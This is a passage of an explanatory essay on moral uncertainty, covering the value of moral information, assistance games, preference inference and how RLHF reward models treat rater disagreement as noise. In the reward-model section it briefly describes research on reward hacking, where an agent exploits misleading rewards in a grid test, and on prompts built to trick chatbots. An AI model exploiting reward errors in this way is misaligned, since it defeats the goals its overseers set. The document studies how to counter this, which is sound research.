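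MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as anything that should change a person's credence in at least one fundamental moral claim. This can include experiences, arguments and intuitions. They value it as they would a weather forecast, by how much it would improve a decision on average, so information that could not change the decision has no value.

In one of their examples, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Spending it on bed nets against malaria would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. Spending it on campaigns against cages for laying hens would let 380 million hens live outside cages for about a year each. The leader is 99 per cent sure that this improvement in the hens' lives has no value, but has a credence of 1 per cent that it is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life per hen. The campaigns therefore have an expected value of 38,000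 years of healthy human life, so the nets are the better choice.

If the leader discovered that the hens matter this much, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million years of life, 3.7 million more than the nets. A 1 per cent chance of that discovery is worth 37,000 years. At $100 per year, the leader should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn whether the hens matter this much.

Moral research rarely gives certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues also consider a leader who consults the philosophical literature. If the leader thinks that the weight of argument favours the right answer 90 per cent of the time, consulting the literature is worth about $2.3 million. At 75 per cent, this falls to about $300,000. Below about 73 per cent, it is worth nothing, because the nets would still be the better choice even if the literature favoured the hens.

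The leader therefore needs to know how reliable moral philosophy is, which is as hard to measure as the reliability of the ten people in the survey. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that people look at how often, and how much, studying ethics has changed their views. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes might be evidence of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues agree that people probably often overreact to new moral considerations, but reply that self-interest and conformity also make people too slow to change their minds. Both points may be correct, but past changes show only how much study moves people's views, and study could be moving them away from the truth.

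### Learning from experience

McGrath's book is more optimistic. Its working hypothesis is that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, including observation and testimony. In one of its arguments, someone believes that an act is seriously wrong and that a certain person is too decent to do such things regularly, but then learns that this person does it all the time. Depending on the details, it may be reasonable to become less sure that the act is wrong.

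Suppose the cook has a credence of 0.8 that boiling lobsters alive is wrong. The cook also has a scrupulous friend who cooks, and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the friend boils lobsters alive if it is wrong and a 0.6 chance if it isn't. If the cook learns that the friend does boil them alive, the cook's credence that it is wrong should fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Different moral hypotheses can therefore predict different observations, once the cook has beliefs about whose conduct tends to be right. A cook with less faith in the friend could reasonably conclude instead that the friend is less scrupulous than they had thought.

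McGrath counts this as direct evidence about morality because, unlike evidence that lobsters feel pain, it doesn't work by establishing a non-moral fact that makes the act right or wrong. Phillips finds the argument persuasive but points out that the evidence is indirect in another sense, since it depends on the assumption about the friend. Phillips also suggests that natural facts can be evidence for a claim whose truth doesn't depend on them. The cook could therefore have empirical evidence for a basic moral principle even if that principle would hold whatever the natural facts were.

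Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, argues that cases like the friend's show only how people who already have some moral knowledge can get more. To explain where it first comes from, Kornblith describes a man who serves himself a far bigger piece of pie than anyone else. The other diners immediately believe that this is unfair. Perhaps people have an inborn capacity to detect unfairness. McGrath denies that we have a special faculty of moral intuition, but Kornblith thinks the book's arguments leave the question open and that psychology could help answer it. Finding such a capacity would help explain why people make these judgments but wouldn't show that the judgments are correct. Kornblith suggests only that the capacity would be reliable in a range of normal environments, which might not include kitchens with live lobsters.

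Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. Williamson also denies that moral knowledge from experience must combine observed facts with moral principles known independently of experience. If that is right, the cook may be able to gain moral knowledge from experience without first establishing a principle by reflection. But this would not help the cook persuade someone who doubts that the experience is a reliable guide.

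### Reducible relative to assumptions

People can reduce their moral uncertainty if they already accept a connection between moral truth and something they can examine, such as other people's judgments. But people who accept different connections can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Two cooks might start with even odds that a lobster's pain counts and see the same survey of ten people, with one assuming a reliability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The first would end with a credence of 0.835 and the second with 0.165. Each cook's uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.646 bits, but their credences would be further apart than before. A much larger survey with the same proportions would make them nearly certain of opposite answers.

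This can't happen to two people who understand Young's problem, because they agree on how the labels depend on the hidden bit. For Young, whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the available ways of gathering data. In ethics it also depends on assumptions about what the data mean, and nobody has found an observation that would settle the question for both cooks.

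## Moral uncertainty as ignorance of what people prefer

Suppose "a lobster's pain counts" means only that the pain matters to the cook, or to everyone the decision affects. The cook would then be unsure about someone's preferences. The two cooks could investigate that question together, because people reveal a good deal about their preferences through what they choose and say.

Bradley and Drechsler place this view between subjectivism and cognitivism. Subjectivists, as they use the word, hold that an outcome is valuable to a person just because the person wants it, so it is hardly intelligible to ask "how much should I value this?" Cognitivists hold that there are facts about value, which a person can get wrong. On the view in between, nothing has value independently of preferences, as subjectivists say, but the preferences are facts that a person may not know.

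Bradley and Drechsler find this plausible for someone choosing between a Porsche and a Ferrari. The buyer may know how fast, safe and comfortable each car is and still not know which to prefer, because that also depends on the buyer's tastes, needs and driving skills. A government can also be unsure how the people affected by a policy will feel about its results. Anyone whose choice will take effect years later can be unsure how they will feel about it, because their own tastes may have changed by then.

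### Learning one's own tastes

Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that in standard decision theory, new information can change a person's probabilities but not their utilities, which measure how much they want each outcome. In 1975, Cyert and DeGroot had proposed a theory in which new information can change both. The utility function contains an unknown parameter, θ. The person starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ, compares how much they enjoy something with how much they expected to, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

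*Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) illustrates the theory with a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 6 to the shopper, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The banana's expected utility is 5, so a shopper buying only one lunch should take the apple, just as if a banana were known to be worth 5.

Under the theory, the best choice changes if the shopper is buying lunch twice. Two apples are worth 12. A shopper who tries the banana first gets 20 from two bananas if they like it, and 6 from a banana and then an apple if they don't. The average is 13, so trying the banana first is better. Houlding reports that Erdem and Keane tested this idea on the detergent purchases of 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers sometimes try a brand to learn about it did slightly better than one in which they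 always buy what currently seems best.

### Machines that learn what people want

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the same structure, except that a machine learns someone else's preferences. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and infers their reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for them. Economists had independently developed very similar methods, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

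*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a two-player game. The human knows θ, which now determines the human's reward function, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both players receive the human's reward, so the robot benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching it.

In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip to the human, and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to the human, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1. But if the robot sees two paperclips and infers that θ is above 0.5, it will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the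 robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore accept a slightly worse result at first to show the robot that the two items matter about equally.

Researchers now call these assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its own beliefs about θ, but the calculations are still very hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to a setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for games that players repeat many times. In the long run, the players earn on average at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed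 conjecture about computation is false.

In all these games the human knows θ, and only the machine is uncertain. A cook who can't decide whether a lobster's pain counts does not fit that description. Cyert and DeGroot's theory is closer to the cook's situation because it describes people who are unsure of their own preferences.

### Preferences in the entropy formula

The latent variable J in the entropy formula is now θ. Suppose a kitchen robot assigns equal probability to the cook wanting to spare lobsters and the cook not minding boiling them, and assumes that the cook acts on this preference nine times in ten. Let Y be what the cook will do next. The robot's uncertainty about Y is one bit, of which 0.469 bits are aleatoric and 0.531 epistemic, as in the lorry example. The aleatoric part comes from the cook's lapses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean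 Utilities* (2025) makes a similar separation by modelling a person as a utility function plus independent random noise.

If Y is what the cook wants, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic, because knowing θ would remove it. It is also easy to reduce. After seeing the cook spare one lobster, the robot should have a credence of 0.9 that the cook wants to spare them, which leaves 0.469 bits. After seeing the cook spare a second lobster, its credence should be about 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits.

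On this view, whether a lobster's pain counts is an empirical question, like whether lobsters feel pain, and uncertainty about it is epistemic. Someone who knew all the non-moral facts would know everyone's preferences and so have no moral questions left. Strictly speaking, then, there would be no moral uncertainty.

### What behaviour leaves open

The robot learned quickly because it assumed that the cook usually acts on their preferences. Without some such assumption, it would have learned nothing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The paper proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A cook who always boils lobsters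 alive may be acting sensibly and not mind doing it. The cook may also hate doing it but always do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and act from habit.

The model researchers most often use has the same ambiguity. It assumes that people choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how rational they are. When β is zero, choices are random, and as β grows, they get closer to perfect. If we reverse the sign of both β and every value, the product doesn't change, so a rational cook and a perverse cook with opposite values make the same choices. Doubling the values and halving β also leaves the product unchanged, so a cook who cares a great deal but is erratic can look just like one who cares less but is more consistent.

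Researchers generally avoid the problem by making assumptions about β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that adjust β for a person's expertise or for the kind of feedback they give. But these assumptions can be wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward function has an error that no number of demonstrations will remove.

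Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of the cook's behaviour doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and "the cook wants to do exactly what the cook does" contains little else, so it is among the simplest. They only conjecture that a reasonable account of someone's values and biases would be more complex. Even if the conjecture is false, preferring simplicity can't distinguish the rational cook from the perverse one, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program.

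Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the cook acts on their preferences nine times in ten or one time in ten. The two possibilities cancel out, as they did in the survey of moral judgments, so the robot's one bit of uncertainty about what the cook wants never shrinks. Unlike the learner in Young's two-input problem, the robot can't reduce its uncertainty by looking elsewhere for data, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the cook doesn't help either, because the robot would have to interpret the answer as another piece of behaviour.

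Even if people were perfectly rational, their choices could leave their preferences ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot starts with a credence of 0.25 in the first shape and sees the person place a block on the side, its credence rises only to 0.4, so it goes on to build the second. In a special class of games, the robot can identify the goal after one move if it makes the further assumption that the person chose the move partly to inform it.

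Intervening can sometimes help an observer detect bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns how often each succeeds. Suppose an option succeeds 75 per cent of the time, but the person overlooks a fifth of the successes. They will act exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only their actions cannot tell the difference. Confirmation bias, which makes people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect. If the observer makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person will give it up, while a sufficiently biased one will discount the failures and keep choosing it. To use this test, the observer must know in advance what kind of bias to look for.

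Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer needs "normative", because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. But suppose a cook boils lobsters every day and feels guilty about it. One observer may think the boiling goes against what the cook really wants, and another may think the guilt is an irrational leftover from childhood. Which view seems right may depend on whether one already thinks lobsters matter. Facts about the cook's brain might help, since the theorem covers only behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which processes are preferences and which are mistakes.

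### What one should prefer

Bradley and Drechsler doubt that the view works for moral questions, even if we can discover people's preferences. Someone may be unsure whether it is more important to help a friend or to further their own interests. If a perfect test showed that they would rather look after themselves, they could accept the result and still wonder whether to help the friend, because they wanted to know what they should prefer. Bradley and Drechsler also suspect that in such cases there is often no existing preference to discover.

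*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related objection to assistance games. The machine is uncertain which utility function the human has, but its design assumes that the human has one. If some values cannot be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there may be no such function. Adding more candidate functions would not help, since each would still rank all outcomes on a single scale. The forum post *Value uncertainty* gives the example of Dana, who values both maximising people's welfare and absolutely respecting their rights. Dana may be certain that she has both values and still not know what to do when they conflict.

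In another of Bradley and Drechsler's examples, someone is deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing. Whichever they choose, they will learn to appreciate the skills it involves, so the decision helps to create the tastes it was supposed to satisfy. The shopper, by contrast, either likes bananas or doesn't, and tasting one reveals which.

Assistance games have trouble with this kind of change. In the original version, θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. They prove basic limits on what the players can learn if preferences instead depend on earlier rounds. For example, a robot that buys someone a violin may be changing the preferences it is trying to learn.

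The person's future tastes could also be counted as facts, which would make uncertainty about what they would come to like after each choice empirical again. But removing that uncertainty may not settle the decision. Suppose the person learns that as a violinist they would rate a life of music at 9 and a life of fencing at 3, and that as a fencer they would give the opposite ratings. They would then know their possible future tastes, but whichever life they chose, they would come to prefer it to the other.

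### Weighing one preference against another

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has only one human, and they leave groups with competing aims for future work. Suppose three diners would each gain 2 units of satisfaction from a lobster boiled alive, and the cook would lose 5 from boiling it. The diners' total gain of 6 exceeds the cook's loss, so someone who wants to maximise total satisfaction should favour boiling the lobster, while someone who wants to minimise the largest individual loss should oppose it. These two people can agree about everyone's preferences and still disagree about whether to boil the lobster.

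The calculation also assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. A person's choices determine their utility function except for its zero point and scale, so doubling all the cook's numbers would predict the same choices. But doubling them would raise the cook's loss to 10, and boiling would no longer maximise the total. Houlding discusses a similar problem for one person with several possible utility functions, which must share a scale before anyone can average them.

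We also have to decide whose preferences to include. If lobsters feel pain, they presumably prefer not to be boiled. Choosing whether to count only human preferences or to include the lobster's already means deciding whether the lobster's preferences matter in themselves, which is what the cook wanted to know.

### Idealised preferences

Some anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can reply to these objections that moral questions are about idealised preferences, the ones people would have if they knew more and had reflected enough. *Value uncertainty* gives the example of Betty, who doesn't value the wellbeing of octopuses but would if she learned more about their neurology and behaviour. On this view, what someone should do about a friend is whatever their idealised self would want them to do, and the right way to weigh competing preferences,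 including a lobster's, is whatever way idealised people would endorse. If so, someone who knew all the idealised preferences would have no moral questions left.

The strongest version of the view appeals to what idealised people would prefer, but it gives up much of what made the view attractive. Nobody has observed an idealised person, so even complete knowledge of what people now want would not settle a moral question. *Value uncertainty* suggests forecasting what many simulations of a person would say after a long time to learn and reflect, but acknowledges that working this out may be impossible in practice.

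It is also hard to say what idealisation involves. A cook might come to care about lobsters after a year studying their nervous systems, but stop caring after a year on a fishing boat. Both years would add to the cook's knowledge. If idealisation means whatever process leads to the right values, the account is circular. If it means one particular process, there is a fact about where that process would lead, and uncertainty about it is empirical. But the cook can still ask why that process should determine what to value, and a further fact about preferences does not obviously answer this. If several processes are equally good and lead to different values, there may be no single answer for the cook to be ignorant of.

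This reply is also open only to anti-realists who think that someone's attitudes make moral claims true or false, so non-cognitivists can't give it. *Value uncertainty* adds that even convinced anti-realists probably shouldn't be certain of their position. A cook with a credence of 0.8 in anti-realism has a credence of 0.2 that there is an independent moral truth about lobsters. A complete list of everyone's idealised preferences might not reveal that truth.

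## Moral disagreement as noise in the data

Companies that train chatbots ask ordinary people which of two answers is better, without waiting for philosophers to agree on what idealised people would prefer. The people they ask often disagree, and the most common statistical model of their votes treats the disagreement as random.

### One reward function plus noise

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score how good an AI system's output is. The company then trains its chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models use a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

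P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the votes. A gap of 0.405 gives the higher-scoring answer 60 per cent of the votes, and a gap of about 2.2 gives it 90 per cent.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, explains that the formula assumes there is one reward function with no randomness in it and that people's votes depart from it by chance, like flips of a biased coin. All the aleatoric uncertainty is therefore in the votes. Uncertainty about the reward function is epistemic, because it comes from a limited number of comparisons.

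Suppose a company shows raters two answers, one stating that a lobster's pain matters morally and one stating that it doesn't, and six out of ten prefer the first. The reward model will learn a gap of about 0.405 between the two answers' rewards. If thousands more people vote in the same proportion, the model's epistemic uncertainty about that gap will nearly vanish. The uncertainty about the next vote will still be 0.971 bits, and all of it will count as aleatoric.

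Some researchers instead use a model in which the reward for each answer is random and follows a bell curve. The wider the curves, the closer the predicted vote is to an even split. This allows one answer to be more divisive than another, but the model still treats the division as aleatoric. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard approaches discard the division altogether by replacing a split vote with the majority's choice, so a vote of six to four looks the same as ten to none.

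### Disagreement labelled as aleatoric

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the classification explicit, under the heading "Preference Uncertainty (Aleatoric)". The method is meant to stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in its reward. It gives each action this score:

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the agent's estimate of the action's value. The epistemic term, σ_m, is the disagreement among several copies of the agent's value estimator. The aleatoric term, σ_h, is the standard deviation of the ratings that annotators give the action. The other three symbols are weights that the engineer sets.

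In one test, an agent moved around a grid in which some squares gave a misleading reward. A standard agent visited those squares about 4,290 times in its last 100 attempts, compared with 274 times for Singha's agent. The annotators were simulated, so the test can't show how the method handles real moral disagreement. Singha acknowledges that the spread of ratings combines random noise with systematic differences in how annotators understand the goal.

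The two sources need different treatment. Suppose all the weights are 1 and σ_m is zero. A kitchen robot values boiling a lobster alive at 6 and serving soup at 4. Three annotators agree about the soup but rate the boiling at 2, 6 and 10, a standard deviation of 4. The score for boiling falls to 6/5, or 1.2, while the score for soup stays at 4, so the robot serves soup.

If the ratings differ only because the annotators make random slips, this penalty is hard to justify in the long run. Averaging 100 ratings would reduce the typical error in the average to a tenth of the standard deviation, but σ_h would stay at about 4, so the penalty would not shrink. If the annotators differ in their values, the penalty makes more sense, because it makes the robot avoid contested actions when an uncontested one is available. That policy is cautious and perhaps sensible for a divided society, but it needs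 to be justified on moral grounds.

### Coin flips and camps

A six-to-four split can arise in different ways. Everyone may be alike, with each person having a 0.6 probability of saying that a lobster's pain counts, as if flipping a biased coin. Or there may be two camps, with 60 per cent of people always saying yes and 40 per cent always saying no. The entropy of the next answer is 0.971 bits in both cases. Learning the next person's camp would reduce this entropy to zero in the second case, but in the first there are no camps to learn about.

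The table also includes a mixed case, in which 62.5 per cent of people lean towards yes, 37.5 per cent lean towards no, and everyone answers according to their own view nine times in ten.

| How people answer | Total (bits) | Removed by knowing the camp (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes with probability 0.6 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 | 52% |
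| Two steady camps | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 | 100% |
| Two camps with occasional lapses | 0.971 | 0.502 | 0.469 | 82% |

A dataset with one anonymous vote per person looks the same in all three cases. Asking people the same question again would tell the cases apart, as the last column shows, provided they don't just remember their first answer. Asking each person several related questions can also help, because members of a camp should answer them in similar ways.

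Someone could still call the whole 0.971 bits aleatoric in the case of the steady camps, but only if the model leaves out people's values. In the same way, the temperature in a lorry counts as noise until someone measures it.

### How much values explain

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried to measure how much of the variation in people's ratings comes from their values. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short list of values and beliefs that might explain them. A second language model reads the profile and predicts how that person rated other items. The second model is trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half.

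The profiles can change a prediction substantially. On whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the second model gave "moral" a probability of 92 per cent for a profile that stressed individual liberty and "immoral" a probability of 94 per cent for a profile that put the collective good first.

Sorensen and colleagues adapt the entropy formula to this setting. Y is the rating, X is the item and V is the value profile:

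Value-epistemic uncertainty = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, V)

Value-epistemic uncertainty is the amount by which knowing a person's values would reduce uncertainty about their rating. Sorensen and colleagues call the uncertainty that remains, H(Y | X, V), aleatoric. They cannot know the true entropies, so they estimate each one from a trained model's logarithmic loss on ratings it has not seen.

They used six datasets. The two on opinions in the United Kingdom and preferences between chatbot replies were too small to give precise results. The table gives the results for the four large ones. Its last column shows the ratio that Sorensen and colleagues propose, which is the information that the profiles provide divided by the total uncertainty.

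| Dataset | Subject | Information from a rater's examples that the profile keeps | Value-epistemic share of all uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American political and social opinions | 74% | 12% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 76% | 11% |
| DICES | Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 71% | 11% |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 94% | 34% |

The two percentage columns compare the profile's benefit with different totals. On OpinionQA, showing the second model up to 32 of a person's own answers reduces its average error from 0.987 to 0.829 nats. Showing it a profile written from those answers reduces the error to 0.870 nats. The profile therefore keeps 74 per cent of the usable information in the answers, which is the basis for the finding that profiles keep over 70 per cent. But the answers don't reveal very much about the person, so the profile removes only 12 per cent of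 the total uncertainty.

The full set of answers removes 16 per cent of the uncertainty, so part of the other 88 per cent, which the formula counts as aleatoric, was due only to information missing from the profile. A longer record or a better model might remove more. ValuePrism gives a clearer example because each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, so the correct profile is available. Supplying it removes 42 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 34 per cent for the profile inferred from ratings.

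The value-epistemic share may also include things other than values. The first model is prompted for a rater's "values or beliefs", so a profile could mention that someone thinks lobsters feel no pain. Any resulting improvement in prediction would count as value-epistemic, although the belief is about an empirical question.

There is good evidence that the raters in some of the data fall into something like camps. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES raters into two groups, each with one shared profile, the two profiles kept 60 per cent of the usable information. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to hate speech. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for everyone. Demographic details such as age, gender and race were almost useless for predicting these raters' judgements. On the hate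 speech data, though, two groups were no better than none, and eight kept only 46 per cent of the usable information. Disagreement there seems to have more dimensions, or else the method failed to find the right groups.

### A voting rule nobody chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that treating differences in values as noise affects what a reward model learns. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the model's data, such as the rater's identity, mood or income, or the instructions the rater received.

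In the paper's main example, a company builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but can seriously harm students who need the grant.

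If, for example, 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20 per cent each gain 20, showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 units. But a comparison records only which option a person prefers, not by how much. Because 80 per cent of users prefer not to see the information, the reward model learns that leaving it out is better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that in such cases, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of options, the standard method for training reward models ranks the options by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. As they define it, an option's Borda count reflects how often people prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

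For example, suppose five diners rank three policies for a restaurant. Three diners prefer boiling lobster alive, then stunning it before cooking, then serving no lobster. The other two prefer stunning, then no lobster, then boiling alive. Boiling alive gets 60 per cent of the votes against each of the other policies. Stunning gets 40 per cent against boiling alive and 100 per cent against no lobster, an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks stunning first, although most diners prefer boiling alive.

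If the company had never asked about taking lobster off the menu, boiling alive would have come first with 60 per cent against 40, even though nobody's opinion of boiling or stunning would have been different. The engineers would have changed the ranking by choosing which options to compare, probably without realising it. Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. The three diners who prefer boiling alive could put it back in first place by falsely ranking stunning last.

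A rule for combining conflicting preferences is a moral choice. Treating disagreement as random noise is such a choice, even if it looks purely statistical, because when people differ in their values it weights preferences without regard to their strength. This isn't always worse than taking strength into account. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so a company that wanted to maximise that average would need other data.

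They propose that a reward model learn a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons favoured helpful answers and half favoured harmless ones, with no label to show which was which. A standard reward model trained on this mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Using the low end is another moral choice, since it favours answers that do tolerably well by every standard over answers that do very well by most.

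Fang and colleagues later showed that comparisons alone can't determine both the average reward and its spread, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They add labels that record whether each answer is above each of two quality thresholds, one low and one high, which is enough to fix the scale. But the resulting spread still doesn't show whether an answer divides people into camps or merely makes them judge carelessly.

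### When noise is the right word

Raters do get tired, misread questions and click the wrong button. If everyone agrees that tormenting an animal for fun is wrong, but a fifth of raters click at random, about a tenth of the votes will approve of it. A model does better to treat those votes as noise, because treating them as a minority view would give moral weight to an opinion that nobody holds.

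A mathematical result supports treating such disagreement as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden influences on people's judgments are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the standard method ranks options by their average benefit. Slips of the finger fit this condition because they are equally likely whatever the options are. The condition fails in the Pell Grant example, where income affects how much people value one option in particular.

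Careless raters can be hard to identify. Sorensen and colleagues suggest looking for people whose ratings no value profile predicts well, but add that such people may be answering at random or have values that the profiles fail to capture. Asking the same question twice shows which raters are inconsistent, but not why. A cook who is 60 per cent sure that a lobster's pain counts might say yes on some days and no on others, after thinking hard each time. The cook's answers would look just like those of someone flipping a biased coin. Paying more attention would make a careless rater more consistent, but it might not do the same for the cook.

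### Spread and moral uncertainty

The spread of people's answers can differ greatly from the uncertainty of the people who give them. If ten cooks are each 55 per cent sure that a lobster's pain matters morally and have to answer yes or no, all ten may say yes. The entropy of their answers is then zero, although each cook has 0.993 bits of uncertainty. If six cooks are instead certain that the pain matters and four are certain that it doesn't, the entropy of their answers is 0.971 bits, even though none of them is uncertain.

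Unanimous raters can all be wrong, which is a problem for Singha's method. The method relies on the assumption that there is a limit to how wrong a reward can be, and this limit is expected to rise with disagreement. If three annotators all fail to notice that lobsters suffer, their ratings have no spread, so the method applies no penalty for their mistake.

Value-epistemic uncertainty has the opposite problem. A perfect set of value profiles would predict every rating and eliminate the uncertainty about them, but it would remove only empirical uncertainty about people. A researcher with those profiles would know who thinks that a lobster's pain counts, and might know why, but would still have to work out who is right.

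### The moral verdicts of language models

Language models can answer the same moral question many times, so researchers also measure the spread of their answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models a choice between two actions in each of 1,367 situations. In 687 of these, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of driving into them. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

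They put each question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two actions. Treating the form as the latent variable lets the entropy formula separate a model's uncertainty within each form from its inconsistency between forms.

Scherrer and colleagues found that most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some models were uncertain even in clear cases, partly because their answers changed with the form of the question. Others had definite preferences in ambiguous cases, and several of the commercial models tended to share them.

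van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied everyday conflicts, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 decided who was at fault, choosing from five verdicts. For 200 of the posts, each model answered 15 times. The entropy of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Since five equally likely verdicts have an entropy of 2.32 bits, this is a range from about 0.10 to 0.36 bits.

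The models' verdicts were easy to change, so these low figures don't show that the models were nearly certain. Small edits, such as altering the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about what repetition alone would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view, without changing the conflict, changed 24.3 per cent, and asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

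Entropy of this kind does contain some information about the dilemmas. Verdicts with high entropy were roughly twice as likely to change when the researchers altered the story. Similarly, when one of the models that write out their reasoning before answering rechecked its conclusion about a post, the others usually did so for the same post. High entropy is therefore a reasonable sign that a case is borderline, at least by the standards the models have learned.

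A model's entropy is a much worse measure of how uncertain anyone should be about the right verdict. The figures depend partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set it to 0.4, while Scherrer and colleagues used 1. Turning the temperature down can lower a model's entropy without giving it any new moral knowledge. The four models in the Reddit study also agreed with one another only 70.8 per cent of the time on average, although each usually repeated its own verdicts. If there is a single correct answer about who was at fault, then when two models consistently give different verdicts, at least one of them is consistently wrong.

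## Moral uncertainty as a third kind

Several writers put moral uncertainty in a category of its own, though they define it differently and give different reasons for separating it. A separate category avoids treating moral uncertainty as noise (aleatoric), which leaves out the question of who is right, or as ignorance (epistemic), which requires some fact to be ignorant of.

### Uncertainty within the utilities

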